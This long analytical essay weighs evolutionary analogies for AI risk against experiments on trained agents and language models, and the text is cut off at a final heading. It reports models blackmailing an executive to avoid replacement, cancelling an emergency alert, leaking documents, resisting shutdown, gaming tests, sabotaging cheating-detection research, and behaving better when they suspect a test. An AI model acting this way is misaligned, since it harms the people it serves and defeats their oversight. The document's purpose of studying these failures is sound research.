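*Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was…?*, a page on the book's website, illustrates the second step with an AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI might come to like smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours, and any of these would get the barn painted. The example for the fourth step is sucralose, an artificial sweetener. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains that our ancestors survived better if they liked the taste of sugar, because sugar contains energy. People later invented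 sucralose, which satisfies that liking but provides no energy.

In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that human extinction would be "a side effect" of the AI's pursuit of something that looks pointless to us. They do not expect the AI to hate anyone. They compare our position to that of orangutans, and Russell makes a similar comparison to gorillas.

One objection is that many people do want children. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *A lot of people want kids* that hardly anyone tries to have as many as possible. Sperm banks have to pay their donors, although a man who cared only about spreading his genes would gladly pay them. This answers the objection, but the mismatch between what people want and what evolution selected for can still be mild. There are more than eight billion humans, so our motives have done little to stop our genes from spreading so far. Yudkowsky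 and Soares would point to falling birth rates and predict that more technology will widen the mismatch.

Their other favourite example, the peacock's tail, is weaker. The tail makes a peacock easier to catch, but peahens prefer it, so it helps him leave descendants. The example shows that the results of selection are hard to predict, not that they work against what selection favours.

Evolution gives the least support to the fifth step, which needs it most. Joe Carlsmith's essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* addresses this step. An AI that loved bright colours but reliably refused to hurt people to get them would be strange but harmless. The economist Robin Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases the book as saying that you can infer little from a mind's training about what it will want in other conditions. If that were true without qualification,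 we should be almost as worried about our own descendants, who will also live in conditions very different from ours.

### How closely training resembles evolution

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, explains the comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* with a program that learns to play Pac-Man. An inner algorithm looks at the screen and chooses moves, while an outer algorithm edits the inner one so that it plays better. In our own case the brain is the inner algorithm and natural selection the outer one. The two cases differ in several ways that matter:

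| | Natural selection | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genes, which affect how a brain grows and learns | The connections that directly produce the behaviour |
| Information in each correction | Roughly, how many offspring an individual left | A separate adjustment for each of billions of connections |
| Who sets the target | Nobody | Developers, who choose the examples and rewards |
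| Checks along the way | None | Developers can test the model, look inside it and retrain it |

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, consider the first difference critical. They have a stake, since they run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work and that critics say will destroy the world. They point out that the genome holds far less information than the brain and doesn't record anything an animal learns in its lifetime. Selection could therefore give our ancestors a sweet tooth but not a detailed set of opinions about nutrition. Training has much finer control. They think it is more like a child's learning, where people largely get what they train for. Someone who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will probably condemn it too.

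The second difference is smaller in some kinds of training than in others. In pre-training, the model gets feedback on every word it predicts. In reinforcement learning, it may work on a task for hours and receive a single score at the end. The software still converts that score into billions of adjustments, but the score shows only whether the task succeeded, not whether the model succeeded for a good reason. As companies train agents on longer tasks, this part of training becomes a little more like selection.

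*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* proposes dog breeding, which Boudry and Friederich also use, as a closer comparison because developers set the target. The essay adds that developers have an advantage over parents, who cannot change what a child's brain finds rewarding, even when the child enjoys being cruel. But tameness may not be enough, according to the essay, because a superintelligence with a dog's psychology might replace us with better owners.

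The fourth difference is real, but checks can fail. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and testing beforehand did not prevent the release. The company withdrew the update within days, which evolution has no way to do, and traced the problem partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

In another 2025 experiment, researchers at Anthropic deliberately gave a model the hidden goal of getting high scores from the automatic scorers used in training, including by exploiting their supposed biases, such as a bias toward recipes with chocolate. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded, and the one that failed could neither look inside the model nor search its training data. The result is encouraging, although the researchers had planted the problem and the model was too weak to make the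 search very difficult.

### Pope's objection

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that we should drop the comparison with evolution. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly increase and the methods that kept it safe stop working. People who predict it often cite humans, whose abilities grew enormously within a short stretch of evolutionary time.

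Pope attributes the rapid growth of human abilities to culture, which allowed each generation to pass on some of what it had learned. Without culture, almost everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. If a brain makes two small updates a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates, after which selection makes one slight change to the genes of the species. Developers do not train a model for billions of steps and then delete what it has learned, so Pope thinks they cannot produce a similar jump by starting to preserve that learning.

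Pope uses the same feature against the argument about goals. Because each brain starts learning afresh, he describes ancestral and modern humans as two separate "training runs" on different data. This counters the common picture of a modern person as a Stone Age person in a supermarket, which would make us an example of a system that behaves well in training and badly afterwards. People today like ice cream partly because they have eaten it and enjoyed it. *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* makes the related point that evolution could not select against a taste for ice cream before ice cream existed, whereas developers who notice a bad habit can correct it.

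Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replied in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that Pope's standard would rule out most arguments from past cases. We would have to ignore any precedent whose mechanism we understood and did not find in AI. But that seems a sensible rule when the mechanism explains the whole result, so the strength of Mowshowitz's objection depends on whether it does here.

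Pope's account probably explains the sudden leap in abilities better than it explains our motives. A modern child learns to like ice cream, but that learning builds on an inborn liking for sweetness that evolved long before freezers. Selection produced this liking but never tested it in modern conditions, which is the kind of mismatch Yudkowsky and Soares need for their argument. Pope could fairly answer that an inborn liking resembles a badly chosen reward more than a badly trained model. The lesson for developers would then be to choose rewards carefully and keep changing them, which evolution could not do. Evolution shows that a mismatch is possible, but its likelihood in AI depends on how training works, which people can study directly.

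### Counting possible goals

Without the evolutionary analogy, the argument rests mainly on the claim that many motives fit the same training. This is a counting argument. *Counting arguments in AI safety* describes the general form: if there are many more Xs than Ys, and we have no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. Suppose ten features always accompany the reward in training and the developers care about only one. If each is equally likely to become the model's goal, the developers have a 10 per cent chance of getting the goal they want.

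In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) attack a version of the counting argument that Carlsmith had used about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share our aims while it plans to gain power. They answer with a parallel argument that has a false conclusion. Of the neural networks that fit any given set of training examples, vastly more fail on new examples than succeed. By counting, we should expect almost every trained network to be useless outside training. In practice they usually work well, because training does not choose at random among the networks that fit.

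This defeats any argument that treats all goals as equally likely. Defenders of the counting argument reply that researchers spent decades finding methods that work well on new examples, and have not yet found comparable methods for motives. That is a reason for caution, but it changes the argument. Counting then shows only how many ways training can fail, and we need experiments to learn how often it does.

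### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) carried out the classic experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of the screen, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. The coin was worth 10 points and nothing else was worth any. A computer generated the levels, so the agent had to learn to play and could not just memorise a route. In every training level, however, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

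After training, the researchers put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, a failure in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. To find out what goal the agent had learned, they made the wall at the end of the level passable. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there, so it had apparently learned to go right rather than to find the wall.

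A later paper, also called *CoinRun* (2023), repeated the experiment with 100,000 levels and 200 million steps of training. The agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, often simply because the coin was in its way. A baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, and the paper suggests that the trained agent did slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

Two other experiments by Langosco and colleagues bear on the dispute about counting and on the comparison with evolution. In one, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. If colour and shape had been equally likely to become the goal, we would expect training runs to differ, but the researchers found consistent results across repeated runs. Belrose and Pope are therefore right that training favours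 some goals over others. But nobody chose to favour colour over shape, and colour would have been the wrong goal if the developers had wanted lines.

In the other experiment, the agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good plan. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could not use. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen that showed what it was carrying. Collecting keys had been an instrumental goal and had become something like a final one, much as a liking for sugar did in humans.

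The problem in CoinRun was easy to fix. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels, the agent became much better at going for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. A maze agent was harder to correct, and kept heading for the usual corner until the cheese it was supposed to find had appeared over quite a large area. In each case the researchers knew which two goals they had to separate, which the developers of a general-purpose system may not know.

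These agents were also very simple. Langosco and colleagues say they did not show the kind of agent Hubinger and colleagues had imagined, one that plans towards a goal. The agent that learned to go right may have learned little more than a habit.

### Unintended goals in language models

Language models offer more realistic evidence. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users code with security flaws and did not mention the flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave harmful answers about 20 per cent of the time, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on security. The code was the same in both cases, so the model seems to have learned something about what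 kind of assistant would write it.

Anthropic's experiment with cheating on coding tasks, mentioned earlier, gave a similar result. In 12 per cent of attempts, the model that had learned to cheat tried to sabotage research on detecting cheating. In both experiments, training on one narrow fault produced a range of others that nobody had asked for. This shows that the side effects of training are hard to predict. But because both experiments started by rewarding or demonstrating bad behaviour, they are much weaker evidence that training a model to be helpful will give it a goal that threatens people.

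A preference can even spread through data that seem unrelated to it. Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. After they trained a second model on the numbers, it named the owl its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. This worked only when both models started from the same original model. A fondness for owls is harmless, but developers who inspected the lists would have found nothing wrong with them.

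Yudkowsky and Soares list further cases in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, including a model that resorted to blackmail in a test. They argue that AI systems have "alien" drives that mostly coincide with helpfulness but diverge from it in unusual situations. Barnett and colleagues reply that every behaviour on the list is recognisably human, since people also blackmail, cheat and flatter. They say the chatbot Grok was copying a human kind of hatred when it praised Hitler. They add that such behaviour is rare among the millions of daily conversations people have with AI.

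They are right that these cases do not support the claim about alien drives. But they also suggest that if we would accept superintelligent humans, we should accept superintelligent machines that are morally similar to humans. This won't reassure anyone who would not trust a superintelligent human. A reader of their essay remarked that a single person who became superintelligent would probably be a disaster, because that person would have selfish aims the rest of us do not share.

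### Copying human motives

If the misbehaviour is humanlike, a model may have learned it from its training text, along with other motives that evolution gave the people who wrote that text. The reply that machines did not evolve would then be true, but it would overlook this way of acquiring evolved motives.

Researchers at OpenAI found evidence for part of this in 2025. They examined models that had begun to behave badly after narrow training of the kind Betley and colleagues used, and found a pattern of internal activity that they called a "toxic persona". In ordinary text, the pattern was strongest in quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it artificially made the model behave worse, and weakening it made the model behave better. The narrow training had apparently brought out a character that the model had learned from its original training text. Training on a few hundred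 examples of good behaviour reversed the change.

Fiction about robots could have the same effect, since it describes how an AI is supposed to behave. Cameron Tice and colleagues tested this in 2026 by training several language models from scratch on different mixtures of text. They then described situations and asked the models to choose between an acceptable action and a harmful one. Models that had read extra documents about misbehaving AI chose the harmful action more often. Extra documents about well-behaved AI had a larger effect, reducing the share of harmful choices from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training the models to be helpful assistants reduced these differences but did not remove them.

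The models were small, with 6.9 billion connections, and choosing an answer to a question is easier than behaving well during a long task. But the experiment comes closer than most to showing cause and effect, because the researchers controlled the models' training text. It also suggests that human writing can make a model better as well as worse. People have written a great deal about kindness and duty, and most stories about murderous computers are meant to make readers side with the victims.

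Yudkowsky and Soares accept that training on human text makes human ideas more prominent in a model. In *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier…?*, though, they argue that a model can learn all about the word "kindness" without pursuing what we mean by it. An actor can play a kind character without being kind. But a model that talks like a fictional villain such as HAL may likewise only be continuing a familiar story, so researchers have to see what it does when it has tools and something to gain.

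## Experiments with bred animals and simulated competitors

Researchers can test some claims about selection and training directly by breeding animals for a single trait, or putting simulated competitors in a world where food is scarce, then watching whether aggression appears. These experiments involve nothing close to a superintelligence, but they help show whether aggression comes with capability, as the evolutionary analogy assumes, or depends on what selection and the environment reward.

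### The Siberian foxes

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, a dark variety of the red fox, at an institute in Novosibirsk. He wanted to understand how wolves became dogs, and suspected that people had started by choosing the animals that were calmest around them. Dugatkin (2018) explains in *The silver fox domestication experiment* that Belyaev's team scored each fox based only on how it reacted to people, and let only the tamest 10 per cent breed. At first the team tested about 100 foxes and bred about a dozen each year, according to Science News' *Fox experiment is replaying domestication in fast-forward*.

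Within six generations a small minority of the foxes licked the researchers' hands, wagged their tails when people approached and whined when they left. Lyudmila Trut, who has led the work for most of its history, reported in 1999 that the tamest class made up 18 per cent of pups by the tenth generation, 35 per cent by the twentieth and 70 to 80 per cent by the time she wrote.

A rough calculation, using an invented figure for inheritance, shows why six generations can be enough. If tameness scores follow a bell curve, the tamest 10 per cent average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. If pups inherit 30 per cent of their parents' advantage, the average rises by about 0.53 standard deviations a generation, or 3.2 in six generations if the spread stays the same. The average fox would then be about as tame as the tamest one in a thousand of the founders.

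The institute also bred a separate line of foxes for aggression towards people. After more than 40 generations of separate breeding, the tame foxes are eager for human contact, while the others are aggressive and hard to handle. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL* describes the difference as genetically determined. Researchers later bred minks and grey rats in the same two directions, according to *A Principal Components Analysis and Functional Annotation of Differentially Expressed Genes*. In each species, breeders produced opposite temperaments by changing how they chose the parents.

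*Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* describes a comparison of foxes from a line bred for tameness for over 30 generations with ordinary farm foxes in Finland. The tame-line foxes were more willing to eat from a person's hand and had less of the stress hormone cortisol in their blood. Crosses between the two kinds fell in between, as expected for an inherited trait. The groups were small, with at most 19 tame-line foxes and 10 ordinary ones.

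### Where the foxes came from

In *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019) traced the experiment's foxes to eastern Canada, where farmers had bred them for fur. According to *Being a Dog*, those farmed foxes had already gone through more than 50 generations of selection for docility. A 1922 photograph in Science News' *Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story* shows a fur farmer on Prince Edward Island holding an apparently tame silver fox. Dugatkin's statement that the experiment started from "what amounted to a population of wild foxes" is therefore misleading.

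Trut disputes how much this matters, because more than 90 per cent of the farm foxes were very fearful or aggressive. *Human Social Evolution* also describes most of the founders as aggressive, fearful or both.

The critics mainly question the "domestication syndrome", a set of traits including floppy ears, curly tails and patchy coats that Belyaev thought came with tameness. Lord and colleagues consider the evidence for it overstated. But according to ScienceAlert, they do not doubt that he bred tamer foxes. The contrast between the tame and aggressive lines also does not depend on wild founders. The criticism does make the six generations a poor guide to how quickly anyone could tame a wild species.

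The foxes also could not work out what the researchers were measuring, and none seems to have behaved tamely only during tests. AI developers may not have this advantage.

### Programs that passed the test and defeated its purpose

Computer scientists can breed programs in much the same way. Their software copies a program with random changes, scores the copies with a formula called a fitness function, and makes more copies of the best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects cases in which the results surprised the researchers, often because the formula did not capture what they wanted.

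In 1994, Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures that could walk. He scored them on their average speed over ten simulated seconds, and they evolved to be tall and fall over. Another team used evolution to repair a faulty program for sorting numbers. Their tests checked only that the output was in order, and the evolved program passed by returning an empty list, which counts as sorted. In a third case, researchers scored programs on how closely their output matched the correct answers, which were kept in text files. One program deleted the files, and the test then gave every program a perfect score.

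Some of these programs harmed their competitors. In 1997 students at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. One evolved program won many games by making a move very far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored copy of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed. The program had no hostility towards its opponents and no information about their memory. Selection kept such moves because they had won games.

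The case most relevant to AI safety comes from Charles Ofria, who studied programs that copy themselves. He wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster, so that he could study something else. After every mutation, his system tested the mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The population got faster anyway. The test always used the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs.

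Ofria then gave the test the same mix of inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but the programs began to vary whether they performed the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that performed them half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test, and could copy itself faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking how fast the programs copied themselves in the main population and removing any that outpaced their ancestors.

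This supports Hendrycks's worry that selection can produce systems that behave well only when tested, even if they are far too simple to plan it. It does not answer Boudry and Friederich's objection that deception cannot explain how selfishness begins, because fast copying was already an advantage. Ofria's solution worked because he could observe every program all the time, which nobody could do with AI systems running on thousands of private computers.

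Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, so the collection shows what can happen but not how often. It also leaves out any cases the researchers never noticed. Most of the problems in it were easy to fix once someone looked at what the programs were doing.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

Aggression can also appear without breeding, in agents that learn from experience. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents to play two simple video games.

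In Gathering, two players collect apples worth one point each, and each apple grows back after a delay. Players can also fire a beam at each other. Hitting a rival earns no points, but two hits remove the rival from the game for a while. After 40 million steps of training, the agents fired often if apples were scarce or if a removed player stayed out for a long time, and less otherwise.

In Gathering, a longer absence gives the successful attacker more time alone with the apples, so a more damaging attack brings a greater reward. This is why longer absences have a different effect from worse injuries in the Hawk-Dove game, which make fighting rarer.

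In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a third player, the prey. When one wolf catches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, and the reward is higher if both are within that distance. The wolves hunted together more when the researchers raised the bonus for a joint capture or increased the reward distance.

The researchers also varied the size of the agents' neural networks, which they suggest may be interpreted as cognitive capacity. Agents with larger networks were more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the larger networks being better at learning the harder skill in each game. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and in Wolfpack, hunting with a partner is harder than hunting alone.

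This experiment was close to a direct test of whether intelligence brings aggression, and the result depended on the game. But it compared only two network sizes, and the standard network had two hidden layers of 32 units each, which is tiny by today's standards.

Later researchers made the dilemmas more complex and looked for ways to resolve them. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) uses a version of Gathering in which apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, so greedy players reduce everyone's future harvest. *SocialJax* (2025) provides a standard set of such games for testing agents, and *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) continues the work on incentives.

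### Language models without food

The agents in Gathering began with no knowledge of the world, while language models start with a great deal from their training text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this background knowledge as a key difference from older simulations. A language model may therefore have learned about hunger, murder and self-sacrifice before a simulation starts.

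Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put eight language models into a world based on Sugarscape, a simulation from the 1990s. Agents move around a grid, use up energy and die when they have none left. They can eat, share energy, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. In longer runs with food available, GPT-4o shared often and attacked occasionally.

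In the harshest test, the researchers put two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. In a second version, they added one sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game. In a separate experiment, they ordered agents to fetch treasure from beyond a poison zone and warned them that stepping on the poison would soon kill them. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model attacked or shared in the harshest test, attacked in the game version, and followed the order to fetch the treasure.

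| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked, "game" version | Obeyed despite poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 0 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 16.7 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 83.3 | 0 | 33.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 83.3 |

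One agent told its victim, "I am forced to attack due to my low energy. No hard feelings." Masumori and Ikegami conclude that models pick up survival habits from human writing. Their figures give little support to their other claim, that larger models are more aggressive. GPT-4o attacked and its smaller version did not, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked as often as the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

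Every percentage in the table is a multiple of one sixth, so there were probably only six trials of each kind. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six normal trials and one of six in the game version. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 8 per cent of the time.

It is also unclear whether the agents had a survival instinct. The instructions did not tell them to survive, but they did say that an agent without energy dies and that it can "attack and kill" others for their energy. A model that continues familiar kinds of story could pick up on these cues. An agent that avoids the poison may be reasoning like the coffee robot, since it can't fetch the treasure if it is dead. The models that obeyed most reliably included some of the most capable, whereas one would expect the opposite if capability strengthened a drive to survive.

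### Cooperation over generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, combined language models with selection. In their game, 12 agents start with 10 units each of a resource. In each round the software pairs them up, and one agent in each pair decides how much to give the other, which receives twice that amount. Everyone gets richer if everyone gives, but each agent does better in the short run by keeping what it has. No two agents meet twice, though a giver can see how generous its partner was to another agent.

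After 12 rounds, the richest half survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies, write their own and join the next generation. The researchers ran this for ten generations, five times with each of three models.

The same selection rule produced different results with different models. Agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous over the generations, those based on GPT-4o became less generous, and those based on Gemini 1.5 Flash showed little reliable change. Even with Claude, cooperation failed to develop in two of the five runs. In those two, the first generation gave away an average of 44 and 47 per cent of its resources, compared with 50 to 54 per cent in the three successful runs.

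Vallinder and Hughes suggest that new Claude agents tended to write more generous strategies than the survivors they had learned from, while new GPT-4o agents tended to write less generous ones. They did not test this separately. If they are right, the strategies changed through both selection and the differences between originals and their copies, which are the second part of the Price equation, and the two sometimes had opposite effects.

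In another version, agents could pay some of their wealth to destroy twice that amount of a partner's. Claude agents did this in only 0.06 per cent of encounters and ended up richer on average than without the option. Gemini agents did it in 14.29 per cent of encounters and became much poorer. Both had the same opportunity to punish, so the difference must come from the models. But all the agents in a run used the same model, and the researchers tried only one kind of game.

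### Survival and sabotage in 2026

In a newer experiment, *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) changed the agents' goals. They gave five small language models a store of energy, which the models used up by producing text and added to by answering exam questions. Models that ran out of energy shut down. The researchers told the models to maximise either their own energy or the group's total.

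In the main experiment, agents told to maximise their own energy never donated any. When a single sentence in the instructions told them to maximise the group's total instead, 29 per cent of one model's actions were donations, mostly to revive larger models that had run out of energy. Some donors then ran out themselves.

When the researchers halved the number of questions from 12 to 6 a round, the three smallest models still survived every competitive run. In a separate test, agents could spend 10 units of energy to make a question worthless to everyone. Only one model did this, four times, and only when competing. Competing agents also showed milder signs of selfishness, such as more often advising several others to attempt the same question, which would split the reward.

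This seems to contradict Gathering, where scarcity made agents aggressive. But the researchers never combined scarcity with the option of sabotage. A saboteur also gained little, because it could not take the energy it denied to others, whereas an agent in Gathering that removed its rival got all the apples. The models were also small, with 4 to 9 billion connections, and may have missed opportunities that a better planner would have found.

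Other results on survival pressure also conflict. Hansen and colleagues cite one experiment in which the pressure made debating agents compete too hard and perform worse, and another in which it made a simulated society more cooperative. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026) notes that simulations of this kind mainly cover short-term coordination or exchanges between two agents.

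### Whether capability or circumstances matter more

Overall, the selection rule and the environment predict aggression better than capability does. The fox breeders got tame or aggressive animals by choosing different parents, and larger networks made DeepMind's agents more aggressive in one game and less so in the other. According to Dugatkin, the tame foxes also learned to follow a person's gaze as well as dogs do, which wild foxes cannot do. In this respect, they became better at understanding people as they became less aggressive.

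One result from DeepMind partly contradicts this. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards were more aggressive in Gathering and hunted alone more often in Wolfpack. Removing a rival benefits an agent only later, so a short-sighted agent has less reason to do it. People usually consider planning ahead part of intelligence, so at least one component of capability did make agents less cooperative in both games. However, patient agents did not learn to attack when apples were very plentiful.

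The language models are a bigger exception. Five of the eight in Masumori and Ikegami's study never attacked, even when starving next to a possible victim. The same selection rule made Claude agents more generous and GPT-4o agents less generous. Circumstances alone cannot explain these differences, and capability does not explain them well either, since GPT-4o attacked most often and the newer GPT-4.1 never did. The differences most likely come from how developers had trained each model, which is itself a kind of selection before the experiment began.

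These experiments also didn't test the situation that worries Bostrom and Russell most, in which one agent is so much more capable than the rest that they can't retaliate. The competitors were roughly equal, or at least able to harm one another, so an attacker usually risked something.

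## Experiments on language models

Companies use language models to read email, run software and finish long tasks. In 2025, researchers tested whether models would interfere if someone tried to switch them off during a task, and many did. The results seem to contradict the critics who say that machines will lack a survival instinct because they did not evolve, but that depends on why the models resisted.

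### The blackmail experiment

Researchers at Anthropic gave 16 models from competing developers access to the email of a fictional company. In the best-known version, the emails revealed that an executive named Kyle Johnson planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. that day, and that he was having an affair. The model could send messages without approval. According to VentureBeat, Claude wrote to Johnson that his wife and the board would receive details of the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

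Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Headlines such as Nolan's (2025) *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* gave the highest figure, which comes from a fictional scenario in which the researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to achieve its goal. According to The Decoder, they had also tailored the scenarios to Anthropic's own models, which makes it more striking that other companies' models behaved similarly. The researchers said at the time that they knew of no such blackmail in real use.

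In this version, the model faced replacement and had a goal that conflicted with the company's plans. The researchers then tested each condition separately. With the conflict but no threat of replacement, all 16 models leaked confidential documents at least some of the time. Self-preservation cannot explain these leaks, which served the goal in the models' instructions at the company's expense.

When the experiment included a threat of replacement but no conflict of goals, the model learned only that a better-performing model with the same goals would replace it. Models still blackmailed the executive, which is hard to explain with the theory of instrumental convergence. Bostrom thought a program might have no reason to prevent its own deletion if an identical copy would carry on its work. In this experiment, the successor would do the work better. Some models wrote that they did not trust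 the claim about the successor's goals, which would give them an instrumental reason to stay. Others wrote that "self-preservation is critical", which sounds more like a survival motive or an imitation of one.

The researchers also tried an extreme scenario in which the executive was in mortal danger in a server room and the model could cancel the emergency alert. Most models cancelled it. Instructions not to endanger people or exploit their private lives reduced but did not eliminate the bad behaviour. Blackmail, for example, fell from 96 to 37 per cent.

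Claude also blackmailed more often when it concluded that the situation was real (55.1 per cent of runs) than when it concluded that it was in a test (6.5 per cent). Claude may behave better when it suspects that someone is watching, but the researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so the difference could have another cause. For example, when Claude examined the story closely enough to notice that it was artificial, it may also have thought harder about whether blackmail was wrong. The figures do count against the reassuring idea that Claude blackmailed people because it knew it was in a test.

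### The shutdown tests

In a much simpler test, Palisade Research gave a model a series of mathematics problems, which it had to request one at a time. Partway through, the researchers warned the model that requesting the next problem would start a program to shut it down. They counted the model as resisting if it answered later problems, which it could do only by interfering with the shutdown.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes the results for 13 models. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interrupted its task lowered its rate to 67 per cent. The rate fell to 2 per cent only when the researchers told it that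 the shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

Researchers at Google DeepMind, including Neel Nanda, suspected that the models were simply unsure which order to follow. They built a similar test with a stricter standard, counting a model as complying only if it asked for the next problem immediately after the warning. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7 per cent of runs when given no instruction about shutdown, and in 84 per cent when told to allow it. When the researchers made clear that shutdown came first and explained how to comply, it complied in all 1,000 runs. It also complied every time when they added that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 runs of each of these two versions.

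In another version, the researchers asked for the shutdown only after the model had finished the problems. All three models then complied every time, even without the clearer instructions. LeCun had predicted this in his debate with Russell, saying that a robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee.

The DeepMind researchers concluded that the test provides little evidence of a survival drive, but they did not claim to have ruled one out. After a thousand runs without resistance, the true rate is unlikely to be above about 0.3 per cent, but only for that task and wording. Palisade saw more resistance when it told models they would never run again, according to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026). Both results could be right if models have a weak preference for staying on that affects their behaviour only when their instructions leave room for it.

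### Confusion or a means to an end

*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* argues that the models resisted for instrumental reasons, because they could not achieve their goals if people shut them down. It points out that three organisations using different methods obtained similar results. The third was Apollo Research, which tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the main experiments share a basic design, in which researchers give a model a goal, add an obstacle and leave a forbidden way around it.

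The instrumental and DeepMind explanations are also more compatible than they seem. Confusion over instructions can explain why a model put the mathematics problems first. Stopping the shutdown was then a way to finish them, which is Omohundro's argument. Nanda and the Palisade researchers agree that something like a drive to complete the task explains much of the resistance. The DeepMind results mainly count against survival as a final goal, because a model that strongly valued its own existence should have resisted at least occasionally when it learned that people were about to wipe it.

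It is less clear how reassuring this is. If models reliably obey a clear statement of priorities, people can keep control by providing one. But people have to foresee the conflict, and few users would think to tell a model that allowing itself to be switched off matters more than finishing a spreadsheet. An instruction about shutdown also doesn't cover other things a model might do to complete a task, such as hiding a mistake.

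Thorstad thinks the shutdown tests show very little about catastrophe. He objects that Palisade tested only one task, that nobody could come to serious harm in it, that clearer instructions removed the resistance, and that the problem lay largely with Grok 4. The first three objections are fair. The fourth is fair only for the tests with added instructions, because without them o3 and GPT-5 also resisted nearly every time.

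### The comparison with ape-language research

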